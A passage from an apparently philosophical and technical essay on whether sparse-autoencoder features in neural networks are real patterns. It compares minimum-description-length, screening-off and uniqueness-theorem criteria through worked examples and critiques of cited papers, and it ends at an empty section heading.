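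The new definition also drops projectibility as a separate condition, so a pattern can satisfy its formula and still be useless for any other data. Suppose someone copies out the first hundred activation vectors from a table, digit by digit. The copy carries information about the table, and nothing simpler carries all of that information, so by the formula alone it is indispensable. Suñé and Martínez consider a related case, in which someone makes any random string real by inventing a data set that consists of two copies of it. They reply that only data sets from actual research should count, but that doesn't exclude the hundred vectors, which are genuine data.

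### Screening off

Ladyman's later chapter defines a real pattern without reference to bits or steps, as something that figures indispensably in projectible generalisations that predict and explain how the world behaves. He concedes that this is vague and thinks each science can make it precise in its own way.

He also stresses that scientific patterns, unlike those in the Game of Life, are lossy. The ideal gas laws use three quantities to describe a system with around 10²³ degrees of freedom, and they recover its behaviour only approximately. Life is also misleading because its grid is the only kind of data there is, whereas a real object in science usually shows up in several independent kinds. Some physicists accepted atoms only when very different experiments gave the same value for Avogadro's number. By this standard, the evidence that a direction is real is weak if it appears only in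 recorded activations. The evidence would be stronger if changing the direction's strength also changed the network's output as expected.

Franklin and Robertson (2024), in *Emerging into the rainforest*, offer more definite admission criteria. They admit a non-fundamental entity if it takes part in dependencies that are novel and that screen off lower-level details. Their 2021 preprint explains screening off with a kettle. Let A be the fact that the water boils, B its temperature and L the detailed motion of its molecules. Molecular motion certainly matters to boiling, so P(A|L) > P(A). But once the temperature is known, further detail about the molecules makes almost no difference:

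P(A|B and L) ≈ P(A|B).

Total cholesterol fails this test as a cause of heart disease, because even when the total is known, the risk depends on how much of it is high-density and how much is low-density. A trout-turkey also fails, because predicting where it will be tomorrow requires predicting where the trout and the turkey will each be.

A dependency is novel if it differs in type from the lower-level dependencies that give rise to it. For example, the tobacco mosaic virus can mottle a leaf, which its individual amino acids cannot do. Two stars orbiting each other have a joint centre of mass that screens off their separate paths around a black hole, but it obeys the same equations as each star does, so Franklin and Robertson don't count the pair as a further entity. They don't require the higher level to be unexplainable in lower-level terms, so viruses count as further entities even if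 biochemists can explain everything they do.

These criteria apply fairly well to features. Someone might use a feature for Arabic script to predict whether the network's next token will be Arabic. The 512 neuron values also help predict this. If they still help a great deal once the feature's strength is known, the feature is like total cholesterol, and the network is probably using some finer distinction. A direction halfway between the features for Arabic script and legal citations would be a trout-turkey, because predicting its effects would require looking up the two original features.

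Franklin and Robertson think the vocabulary of information theory is useful but that we could do without it, and that screening off explains why compression is possible. Their view is harder to turn into a single score, because screening off has to be checked separately for each thing one wants to predict. Description length puts every feature on the same scale.

### Simpler models and compressed data

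Dennett noticed that high-level models are much simpler than low-level ones and inferred that they are compressed versions of the same data. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), Millhouse argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this inference and undermines the usual justification for real patterns. A pattern could exist without helping much to compress the data. A program that sorts photographs by whether they contain cats may rely on a genuine regularity, but its answer is one bit per photograph and hardly helps to reconstruct the pixels. Similarly, a feature might strongly affect what a network does but account for so little of the activations that it saves almost no bits.

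Another risk is that people read patterns into data where none exist. His proposal to judge a pattern by how hard it is to interpret a system as having it addresses this risk. The Santa Fe Institute, where he was a fellow, gives the example of researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner to warn neuroscientists, and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. We should similarly suspect that a feature isn't real if its label needs a long list of exceptions.

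Others doubt that a definition can rule out unreal patterns. Andersen, in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, thinks that critics who invent perverse patterns to fit the definition misunderstand its purpose, because methodological considerations, not the definition, should exclude bad examples. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, denies that the criteria of Dennett or of Ladyman and Ross can separate real patterns from unreal ones.

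### What the view demands of a feature

A feature that is real in Ladyman and Ross's sense has to shorten the description of activations outside the sample used to find it. A dictionary can fit accidents of its training sample that won't recur. Researchers therefore have to fix the feature directions first, then count the bits needed to describe activations on new text.

The feature must also support predictions about new inputs. An SAE's encoder is given each activation before it sets the feature strengths, so a dictionary can compress new activations without predicting anything about them. A prediction has to start from something other than what it predicts. For example, someone might predict from a passage of text that the Arabic feature will be active, or predict from the feature's strength what the network will do next.

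Finally, removing the feature must make the total code longer, even after the strengths of the remaining features are readjusted. The test is only fair with this readjustment, because the remaining features may be able to encode what the removed one did. The total should also include the bits needed to describe the feature itself, so that the test measures a net saving. This differs from Suñé and Martínez's criterion, under which a pattern that adds even slightly to what the others provide is never dispensable.

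### A feature and its near-duplicate

A hypothetical example is a dictionary for a layer of 512 neurons, applied to a sample of one million new tokens, 10,000 of them in Arabic script. Feature A is active on exactly those 10,000 tokens. Under a simple code that treats each feature independently, including A adds the following to the description length.

- The direction consists of 512 numbers at 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits.
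- The on-off record of a feature active on 1% of a million tokens takes about 80,793 bits.
- The strengths, at 6 bits for each active token, take 60,000 bits.

The total is 148,985 bits. Suppose that correcting the reconstruction without A takes 60 more bits per Arabic token, even after the other features have readjusted. A then saves 600,000 bits on corrections, a net saving of 451,015 bits, so it easily passes the removal test.

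Feature A′ is active on the same tokens as A and points in nearly the same direction, but it fits slightly less well. Used alone, it saves 55 bits per Arabic token. If A is already in the dictionary, A′ can only account for what A leaves unexplained, which saves one more bit per token.

| Added to the other features | Cost of features (bits) | Saved on corrections (bits) | Net saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
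| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 148,985 | 600,000 | 451,015 |
| A′ only | 148,985 | 550,000 | 401,015 |
| Both | 297,970 | 610,000 | 312,030 |

If A is in the dictionary, adding A′ makes the description 138,985 bits longer, so A′ fails. Because the two features are always active together, a better code might omit the second on-off record. A′ would still require 68,192 bits and save only 10,000.

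But if training had found A′ and missed A, removing A′ would lengthen the description by 401,015 bits, and A′ would count as indispensable. Adding A later would save 60,000 bits on corrections but take 148,985 bits to encode, so this time A would fail. Whether each feature is indispensable or redundant therefore depends on whether the other is already included, even though the features themselves are unchanged.

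The order of removal matters too. In a dictionary that contains both features, removing either one shortens the description, so a researcher who tested every feature against the full dictionary would mark both as dispensable. Deleting both would lengthen the description by 312,030 bits and leave no feature for Arabic script. The safe procedure is to remove one feature at a time and recompute the rest after each removal.

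Comparing whole dictionaries resolves this case, since the one with A alone is 50,000 bits shorter than the one with A′ alone. If A′ had also saved 60 bits per token, the two dictionaries would have been equally long, and we could tell that the dictionary needs one of these features but not which.

Feature splitting raises the same problem on a larger scale. When a dictionary already has one broad feature for base64 text, separate features for the letters and digits in that text may add little, and they are justified only by whatever extra accuracy they bring. The broad feature may in turn add nothing to a dictionary that already has the narrow ones.

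Suñé and Martínez's definition doesn't depend on the order of discovery, because it compares each pattern with every other possible pattern, not just those already in the dictionary. But it discards a pattern only in favour of a simpler one, so it would not choose between A and A′ if the two directions take equally many bits to state.

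## Choosing a dictionary by minimum description length

Engineers were comparing whole dictionaries by code length well before anyone fitted one to a language model. They learn dictionaries from small patches of images and use them to remove noise or recognise textures. They have to choose how many directions the dictionary should contain and how many may be active on one patch, and they mostly tuned both numbers by hand. In *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2010) instead chose the values that minimised the total code length in bits.

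### Image patches

For a set of patches Y, their total is

L(Y) = L(E) + L(A) + L(D),

where D is the dictionary, A holds the strength of every direction on every patch, and E holds the reconstruction errors. They encode the errors to the precision of the original pixels, so the description is lossless and nobody has to choose a tolerance.

In the extended version of the work, *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) use roughly ½ log₂ n bits to encode each number in the dictionary, where n is the number of patches. A sample of n patches determines such a number only to within about 1/√n, so more digits would waste bits. With a million patches, each number takes about 10 bits. A dictionary of 250 directions for 8 × 8 pixel patches then takes 160,000 bits, or 0.16 bits per patch.

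To encode a patch, their algorithm starts with no active directions and repeatedly adds the one that shortens the description most. It stops when adding another direction wouldn't make the description shorter, so a complicated patch can use more directions than a plain one. To choose the dictionary's size, they train a dictionary that is deliberately too large and then prune every direction that makes the average description longer, such as a redundant near-duplicate.

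On a collection of photographs, the procedure ended with 250 directions and 4.08 bits per pixel, compared with 8 for a plain list of 8-bit pixels. Ramírez and Sapiro call beating the raw description the basic sanity check for any use of MDL, and Dennett made the same comparison with his bit map. In a test on noisy images, their method usually did slightly worse than a well-known method with carefully tuned settings. They also trained a separate dictionary for each of several textures and assigned each patch of a new image to the texture whose dictionary described it in the fewest bits. About 7.5% of the assignments were wrong. This result is more relevant to whether patterns are real, because the code lengths predicted each patch's texture, which was not part of the code.

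Ramírez and Sapiro treat sparsity as "a modeling device and not a hypothesis about the nature" of the images, so they do not claim that photographs are made of the 250 directions in their dictionary. Their view is close to the instrumentalist position on features. They describe the method as free of parameters, and the user doesn't have to set any, but whoever designs the code still makes some of those choices. When they trained with ordinary squared error instead of their measure of error, the dictionary shrank from 250 directions to 245 and the description grew to 4.12 bits per pixel.

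### The bounce

Researchers at Anthropic came to description length while looking for a definition of "feature", having found all the ones they had considered unsatisfying. They also needed a way to choose a dictionary's size without missing features or splitting a true one into pieces. "Features as The Simplest Factorization", a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), suggests that defining features as whatever gives the simplest factorisation of the activations might solve both problems.

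In a factorisation, the table of activations A is the product of a table of sparse strengths S and a dictionary D. To measure how simple a factorisation is, the researchers sorted the entries of each table into 100 bins by size and treated the share of entries in each bin as a probability P. They added up −log P over all the entries to get the total information. A larger dictionary adds entries to D, but it may also allow a sparser S, which takes less information because most of its entries are zero.

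They tested the measure on artificial data, generating sparse vectors from a chosen number of underlying factors. They projected these vectors at random into 32 dimensions and tried to recover the factors with dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities. When they plotted reconstruction error against total information, the curve "bounced" where the dictionary's size matched the true number of factors. Dictionaries of that size gave all the best trade-offs between error and information, and also contained the directions closest to the true ones.

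According to the note, similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find. This goes further than Ramírez and Sapiro, who used code length to choose a model, not as evidence for realism about features. In the note, the researchers asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, and they expected their formula for total information to change. They also said nothing had yet persuaded them that sparse factorisations reveal the "fundamental truth" of a model and not just a convenient view of it.

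The artificial data were built as sparse sums of fixed directions, so the experiment shows that minimizing total information can recover this structure when it exists, but not how the measure behaves on data with a different structure. A low point in description length is not very surprising on its own, since one part of the total usually falls as the dictionary grows while another rises. The low point was informative in this experiment because it matched the number of directions the researchers had used to make the data, but nobody knows the corresponding number for a language model.

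### Activations as a message

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied MDL to SAEs directly. They imagine that someone wants to send a network's activations to a friend, who will accept any reconstruction whose error is within a tolerance ε. The sender runs the SAE's encoder on each activation x and transmits the resulting feature strengths z. The sender also transmits the decoder, which the friend uses to turn z into the reconstruction x̂. The encoder stays at home, since the friend never needs it. The description length is therefore

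DL = bits for z + bits for the decoder,

and the best SAE is the one with the smallest DL among those whose loss is below ε. The loss can be the reconstruction error or the damage to the network's predictions when x̂ replaces x, and how to set ε is a separate problem.

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of their calculations because its share of the description length is negligible on a large data set. They also leave out the reconstruction errors, which they limit with the tolerance instead. Of the three parts that Ramírez and Sapiro counted, only the feature strengths remain.

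Ayonrinde and colleagues present this as a version of Occam's razor, a rule for choosing between explanations. In a footnote, they say they "make no guarantees" that an SAE's features are the true generating factors of the system. They do conjecture that SAEs compress activations well because the true features are sparse, but their procedure doesn't depend on that conjecture.

### Independent additivity

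The shortest message might be useless to a person. A powerful nonlinear decoder could rebuild the activations from a very short string of numbers, but the meaning of each number might depend on all the others. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, and nobody could learn how every pair interacts.

Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a whole set of active features, and e(zᵢ) is the explanation of one of them, then

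e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

People should be able to understand each feature alone, and adding those explanations together should explain the whole. The meaning of "adding" depends on the kind of explanation. An SAE's ordinary decoder meets the requirement for reconstructions because it sums one vector per active feature. For explanations in English, adding is roughly like listing adjectives, as when "big", "blue" and "bouncy" together describe a ball. A linear decoder doesn't guarantee that English explanations will combine this neatly.

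The requirement that each feature make sense alone also restricts the code. Ayonrinde and colleagues reason that the sender should encode each feature separately, so the description length is the sum of the features' individual entropies. This sum equals the entropy of all the features together if they are independent, and is larger if some features help to predict others. The researchers deliberately accept this extra length. So when two dictionaries make exactly the same distinctions between inputs, the one whose features depend less on one another has the shorter description.

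### Bits per token in GPT-2

For a quick estimate, Ayonrinde and colleagues use an upper bound that requires only three numbers:

DL ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D).

Each active feature takes log₂ D bits to identify, where D is the number of features in the dictionary, and B bits to record its strength. At a fixed level of error, a lower L0 usually requires a larger D. Minimising L0 alone therefore leads researchers towards very large dictionaries, while the log₂ D term counters this by adding bits for each active feature as the dictionary grows.

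They apply the bound to a publicly available SAE for the eighth layer of GPT-2, with 25,000 features, of which an average of 65 are active per token. At 7 bits per strength, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. They compare this with two extremes. The first sends the layer's 768 activations unchanged, at 7 bits each. The second uses a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that exactly one feature is active each time. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so this dictionary has 50,257¹²⁸ entries.

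| Description | L0 | Bits per token as printed | Bits per token from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text | 1 | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The last printed figure is wrong. Identifying one of 50,257¹²⁸ entries takes 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 bits for the strength, giving 2,006, but the printed figure comes from multiplying by 7 instead. With the correction, the SAE still has the shortest description, but the huge dictionary's description is shorter than that of the raw activations instead of much longer.

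The comparison favors the SAE, which explains only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the two alternatives are exact. Ayonrinde and colleagues admit that this is slightly unfair, but the advantage looks more than slight. If the friend wants the exact numbers, the sender must also send corrections for the SAE's errors. With 7% of the variance left over, the typical error is about a quarter the size of the typical activation. Halving the error saves one bit per number, so sending the corrections instead of the activations themselves saves about 1.9 bits for each of the 768 numbers, or 1,470 bits per token. Sending the features takes 1,405 bits. On this rough estimate, the SAE barely beats the bit map as an exact description, and most of its advantage in the table comes from leaving the errors uncorrected.

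A better code would reduce the SAE's description length somewhat. The bound includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the 65 active features, although the order carries no information. With Ramírez and Sapiro's code, the sender transmits the number of active features and then identifies the combination, which would save about 290 bits per token.

Leaving the dictionary's own size out of the description length makes little difference for the SAE, but it matters for sparser dictionaries. The SAE's directions contain 19.2 million numbers, which add about 0.13 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text would be impossible to send, because the number of entries is 602 digits long. A smaller dictionary could memorise the billion activations in one data set. Identifying an entry would take 30 bits, or 37 with a strength, compared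 with 1,405 for the SAE. By the formula alone, this dictionary is better than the SAE. It is worse only if the sender must also send its billion entries, or if the friend also wants activations from new text.

### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

To choose an SAE more carefully, Ayonrinde and colleagues propose the following procedure.

1. Choose the tolerance ε.
2. Train SAEs of different sizes and sparsities that all stay within it.
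3. Round the feature strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. For each feature, record how often each rounded strength occurs, and compute the entropy of that distribution. The description length is the sum over all features.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest sum.

Without the rounding, the strengths could take up any number of bits. The procedure takes a lot of compute because it involves training many SAEs to use only one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that future work could put the entropy directly into the training loss.

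They tried the procedure on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. All their SAEs had about the same reconstruction error on test images, a mean squared error of 0.0150, and about 5 bits per strength were enough to keep the error at that level.

Narrow SAEs with many active features had long descriptions, mainly because the strengths of all those features had to be encoded. Their features were small fragments that could belong to almost any digit, or diffuse patterns over the whole image. Very wide SAEs with few active features also had long descriptions, because identifying the active features took many bits. Their features looked like whole digits memorised from the data. An SAE between these extremes had the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes that could each be part of several digits.

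This result is appealing because a person might also describe a digit by its strokes, and MDL found them without any information about pens or which digit an image showed. Ayonrinde and colleagues regard the low point as a bounce like Anthropic's, but in data that nobody had constructed to have one. However, MNIST has no known number of true features, so the low point can't be checked as Anthropic's could. The judgement that the features are strokes also rests on looking at a sample of them. And the bits needed to describe the dictionary aren't negligible on a data set this small. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so at 5 bits per number, every 1,000 features add about 65 bits per image. Counting these bits would favour narrower dictionaries and might move the low point.

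The more serious limitation is that the SAEs were trained on images rather than on a neural network's activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe an earlier, corresponding experiment that applied dictionary learning to the activations of small MNIST digit classifiers with 16 to 64 neurons per layer. The features were often easy to interpret, but they were templates for particular ways of drawing a whole digit. The researchers had thought they might see features for edges, lines or loops, but they found none.

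Anthropic's researchers also looked for an "elbow", a sparsity or dictionary size beyond which the reconstruction error would fall only slowly, and didn't find one. To get a low error, they needed either about as many features as images or many active features on each image. The two experiments don't contradict each other, since Anthropic did not choose its dictionaries by description length. But they suggest that the best description of a set of images may differ from the best description of what a network computes from them. MDL can't determine which of these to describe, or whether to describe the network's weights instead.

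### When splitting saves bits

Feature splitting is the clearest case where minimising L0 and minimising description length lead to different dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two properties, A and B, each either present or absent. One dictionary has a feature for each property and adds their directions when both are present. The other has three features that never occur together: A without B, B without A, and both at once. The reconstructions are identical, but the second dictionary always has a lower L0 because it uses one active feature when both properties are present, while the first uses two. If researchers reward sparsity alone, an SAE will always gain by splitting features this way.

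Description length gives a less one-sided answer. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. Each feature then has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the two-feature dictionary takes 0.938 bits per input regardless of how often A and B occur together, while the length for the three-feature dictionary depends on how often they do.

| Inputs with both A and B | Two features: L0 | Two features: bits | Three features: L0 | Three features: bits |
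|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.175 | 0.937 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.12 | 0.685 |

If A and B are independent, splitting takes more bits even though it lowers L0. Splitting makes no difference to the number of bits when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs. At 8%, where each property nearly always occurs with the other, the three features take far fewer bits. These figures leave out the bits for the third direction in the dictionary, which would count slightly against splitting.

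*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) illustrates the same trade-off with an example. Someone with a very small vocabulary might define the word "sidewalktree" because trees and pavements so often appear together. To mention a tree in a field, they would have to say something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is longer than the single word they could use if trees and pavements had separate words. The compound word is worth having only if trees and pavements rarely appear separately.

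The preference for one dictionary over the other comes entirely from encoding the features separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four cases (neither property, A alone, B alone, and both). Encoding the case directly would take 0.938 bits with either dictionary when A and B are independent, and 0.680 bits when they coincide on 8% of inputs. MDL by itself therefore gives no reason to choose between them, apart from the bits needed to describe the extra direction. The preference depends on independent additivity, a requirement that Ayonrinde and colleagues adopted for the sake of human readers. A realist who claims that the network really has two features, not three, would need some other reason to encode them one at a time.

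The example also assumes that A and B are each either absent or present at a fixed strength. If their strengths vary separately, one fixed direction for "both" can't reproduce every combination, so splitting also increases the reconstruction error.

### Animals and birds

Some features are related in ways that can make a code more efficient. Every bird is an animal, so a "bird" feature should be active only when an "animal" feature is. A conventional SAE can lower its L0 by learning "bird" and "other animal" as separate features that never occur together. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose sending the animal feature first and the bird feature only if an animal is present, so that the features form a tree. They argue that this still satisfies independent additivity, because a person can understand each tree as a unit.

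Suppose that animals appear in 10% of inputs and birds in 2%.

| Features and code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "other animal", encoded separately | 0.10 | 0.544 |
| "Animal" and "bird", encoded separately | 0.12 | 0.610 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if there is an animal | 0.12 | 0.541 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the tree always takes fewer bits than the conventional pair, although its L0 is higher. The paper gives that L0 as the probability of an animal plus the probability that an animal is a bird, which would be 0.30. The second term should be the probability of a bird, which makes the L0 0.12.

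Because these features are so rare, the tree saves less than 0.003 bits per input. If every active feature also needs a 7-bit strength, each bird requires two strengths in the tree but only one in the conventional dictionary. The extra strength adds 0.14 bits per input, far more than the saving. The tree would need more accurate reconstructions to make up the difference.

In the middle row, the features "animal" and "bird" give the longest description in the table under the conventional code and the shortest under another, so a researcher who had tried only the conventional code would have rejected them.

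### A price for each direction

Later researchers have put a charge for the dictionary back into the calculation. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, add a third term to the usual penalties on reconstruction error and total feature strength:

‖X − DR‖² + λ₁‖R‖₁ + λ₂ Σₖ maxᵢ |Rₖᵢ|.

X is the data, D is the dictionary, and Rₖᵢ is the strength of direction k on input i. The new term adds up the greatest strength that each direction reaches on any input. A direction that is never active adds nothing, and one that reaches a strength of 1 on a single input adds as much as one that does so on a thousand. Because the penalty for using a direction doesn't grow with the number of inputs that use it, the term tends to eliminate directions that are used on only a few unusual inputs.

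Zhao and colleagues interpret the new term as the description length of the model and the other two as the description length of the data. A follow-up, *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (Zhao, Tang and Li, 2026), describes three code lengths, for the errors, the strengths and the directions, which are the same three parts that Ramírez and Sapiro counted in 2010. The match is only approximate, because the terms aren't actual bit counts. Zhao and colleagues derive them from assumed probability distributions, using the correspondence between code length and −log P and approximations that hold only when most strengths are small. The derivation also predicts how heavily to weight the terms. It gave 1.31 for λ₁, close to the 1.33 that worked best in a search over many values.

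In one comparison, they trained several methods on 2,000 greyscale patches of 8 × 8 pixels from small photographs. Their method used 19 directions and had an error of 0.099, while a recent type of SAE used 61 and had an error of 0.104. The errors varied enough between repeated runs that this difference may be due to chance, so the main evidence for their method is that it used fewer directions. But each patch has 64 pixels, so a dictionary of 19 directions doesn't need superposition. A method that does well on such data might do badly on a language model, where researchers expect far more features than neurons.

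Zhao and colleagues also tried their method on the internal activity of a real network. LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about images, and part of it turns each image into a list of vectors that a language model takes as input. Using a dictionary of 1,024 directions and coarser rounding, they compressed these vectors to an eighth of their size. Accuracy on a standard set of questions fell only from 78.5% to 76.9%, without any further training. The dictionary evidently kept most of the information the language model needed, but they didn't test whether any of the directions stands for something a person could name.

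## The case that one sparse dictionary is best

In the A-and-B example, two dictionaries made the same distinctions, and only the choice of code favoured one of them. A realist can reply that the example is unusually uninformative because each feature is either on or off. If the features' strengths vary and they occur in enough different combinations, sparse data can determine their dictionary almost completely, regardless of the code. Researchers in signal processing and neuroscience proved the first such theorems well before SAEs, and a recent theory applies the idea to language models.

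### Lines, planes and intersections

If data points fill a plane, any two non-parallel directions in the plane can rebuild every point exactly, so the data give no reason to prefer one pair to another. If only one feature is active at each point, the points instead lie on a few lines through the origin, and each line gives the direction of one feature.

If two features are active at a time, the points lie on planes, one for each pair of features. The plane for A and B meets the plane for A and C in a line along the direction of A. So anyone who can find the planes can recover the features by intersecting them. The data still don't determine the order of the features, or whether a direction should be twice as long and its strengths half as large, but neither matters much.

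The argument requires different combinations of features to produce different data points. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, studied the easier problem of finding the sparsest combination for a given point when the dictionary is already known. If at most k features are active at once, different combinations always produce different points as long as every 2k directions in the dictionary are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This is called the spark condition. Garfinkle and Hillar (2019) point out in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* that almost every choice of directions satisfies it if the space has at least 2k dimensions. A layer of 512 neurons therefore allows up to 256 features to be active at once, however large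 the dictionary is.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that sufficiently varied sparse data determine the dictionary uniquely among those that satisfy the spark condition and some further assumptions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed the assumptions about rival dictionaries. They still assume that a dictionary satisfying the spark condition generated the data, with at most k features active at a time, and that the data include enough points for every combination of k features. Then any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k features per point, has the same directions up to order and scale.

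The proof relies on the pigeonhole principle. A rival dictionary has only finitely many combinations of k features, so if one combination of the original features supplies enough points, a single rival combination must account for at least k independent ones. That rival combination then spans the same plane (or the same higher-dimensional space, if k is more than two). Once all the planes match, the lines where they intersect must also match.

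The main practical difficulty is the number of points required. A dictionary of 16 features has 1,820 combinations of four. A dictionary of 4,096 features has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ combinations of 40, so no data set could include them all. Garfinkle and Hillar show that far fewer combinations can be enough. For example, we can arrange the 16 features in a four-by-four grid and use only the rows and columns as combinations. Each feature is then in one row and one column, and no other feature is in both. These eight combinations are therefore enough to single out every feature, although the theorem still requires more than 5,460 points from each combination.

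Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for noise and for a dictionary that is too large. If the noise is small enough, the error in each recovered direction is at most proportional to it. A dictionary of 18 features that fits the data from the grid must still contain at least 14 of the original 16, to within that error. With more data, similar guarantees hold if researchers minimise the average number of active features instead of capping it, which is closer to what they do with SAEs. The dictionary still needs a maximum size, because otherwise it could have a separate entry for every data point.

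### Rivals with fewer features

These theorems assume that researchers know roughly how many features there are, which nobody knows for a language model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, let both the size of the dictionary and the cap on active features vary. They postulate that the activation for every input x is exactly

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

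where the strengths z are never negative and at most K of them are above zero. They call these M features atomic. They also call K the "description length", but it is a cap on active features and has nothing to do with bits.

They impose two conditions. The first is that the directions must be distinguishable, so two different combinations must produce activations that differ by at least a fixed proportion of the difference in strengths. This is a stricter form of the spark condition. The second is that the combinations must be rich, so for every set of K features, the strengths that occur must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional spaces. If K is two, the points on a plot of one feature's strength against the other's must not all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin.

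Their Theorem 1 concerns any rival dictionary that has distinguishable directions and reproduces every activation exactly.

- The rival's cap on active features can't be lower than K.
- If it has M features and a cap of K, it is the same dictionary, possibly in a different order.
- If it has fewer than M features, it must use at least 2K of them at once on some inputs.

Peng and colleagues explain this as a game in which someone tries to design a smaller vocabulary. The player might replace "tree" and "sidewalk" with "sidewalktree", but would then have to add "nosidewalk" to describe a tree in a field and "notree" to describe a sidewalk on its own. The vocabulary grows from two words to three, and these descriptions become longer. According to the theorem, an exact vocabulary that is smaller by even one word sometimes needs twice as many words for a description.

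The first two parts of the proof are close to the classical argument about planes. For the third part, Peng and colleagues suppose the rival's cap is below 2K and link each atomic feature to the rival features needed to rebuild it. Any group of up to 2K atomic features is linked to at least as many rival features, because fewer directions could not rebuild them all. Any group of up to K is linked to fewer than 2K rival features, because a single rival combination has to cover the whole group. They prove that when both facts hold, every atomic feature can be paired with a different rival feature, so the rival must have at least M features. They proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the final versions, and have released proofs for verification in Lean, a proof-checking program.

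For most sets of directions, a considerably smaller rival does even worse. Another theorem in the same paper shows that its cap must be at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M, where d is the number of dimensions and M′ is the rival's size. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a rival with 10% fewer features would sometimes need at least 309 active features, regardless of K.

Theorem 1 doesn't show that the atomic dictionary has the shortest description in bits, because it only establishes that a rival reaches 2K active features on *some* inputs. If this happened on one input in a million, the average description length would hardly change, and a smaller dictionary could still have the shorter total. Always using twice as many active features would be very inefficient. Under the formula for the GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 features, each active feature takes 21.6 bits. A rival that always used twice as many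 would break even only if each one took 10.8 bits, which would mean a dictionary of just 14 features.

### Dictionaries that are too small

Real SAEs are probably too small to contain every atomic feature, and they don't reproduce activations exactly. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, is about dictionaries like these. It assumes that researchers use the correct cap, K, and that training brings the average squared error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also assumes that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other, and that the strengths of active features vary continuously.

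Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature i is active. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all the features beyond the m most common. A dictionary of m features recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that depends on neither m nor M. Recovering a feature means that one of the learned directions is close to the true one, and that the learned feature is active on nearly the same inputs. In terms of the vocabulary game, someone who is allowed only a few words will mostly choose existing words that are useful in daily life, and will keep them when allowed more.

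The proof starts with a dictionary that keeps only the m most common atomic features. Its error is at most K × T(m), so a well-trained dictionary can't do much worse. If the error is small compared with pᵢ, the dictionary must accurately rebuild most of the activations that contain feature i. It is harder to show that the dictionary uses one stable combination of learned features for each atomic combination, because in principle many combinations could each cover part of the same space. Distinguishability prevents this by ensuring that the best combination can't change abruptly between nearby points. Intersecting the stable combinations then leaves a single learned feature that matches feature i.

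The theorem guarantees very few features unless the rare ones are very rare. If the prevalence of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the number of features guaranteed grows as m^(1 − 1/α). The table shows m^(1 − 1/α), which must be multiplied by an unknown constant to give the number guaranteed.

| Exponent α | Dictionary of 4,096 | Dictionary of 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
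| 1.2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 51 |
| 2 | 64 | 362 |
| 3 | 256 | 2,580 |

With an exponent of 2, the number of guaranteed features grows as the square root of the dictionary's size, so doubling that number requires a dictionary four times as large.

The constant C weakens the guarantee much further. For a cap of 32, which Peng and colleagues used for their own dictionaries of 4,096 features, the proof gives a value of C above 10³⁰⁰⁰. The theorem would then guarantee even the most common feature only if the omitted features were active less than once in 10³⁰⁰⁰ inputs. Constants in proofs like this are often far larger than necessary, and the researchers say their simulations suggest the bound isn't tight. But the proof itself guarantees nothing about the dictionaries people have trained.

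In simulations, Peng and colleagues generated data from 4,096 known features in 512 dimensions, with exactly eight active at a time, and trained SAEs of several sizes on it. The SAEs recovered a much larger proportion of the true features than the theorem guarantees. In one setting with the correct cap, about 94% to 96% of the features in each smaller dictionary also had a close match in every larger one, judged by when and how strongly they were active. The theory also predicts such matches in real SAEs, and the researchers found many across dictionary sizes and across training texts.

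### Parents and children

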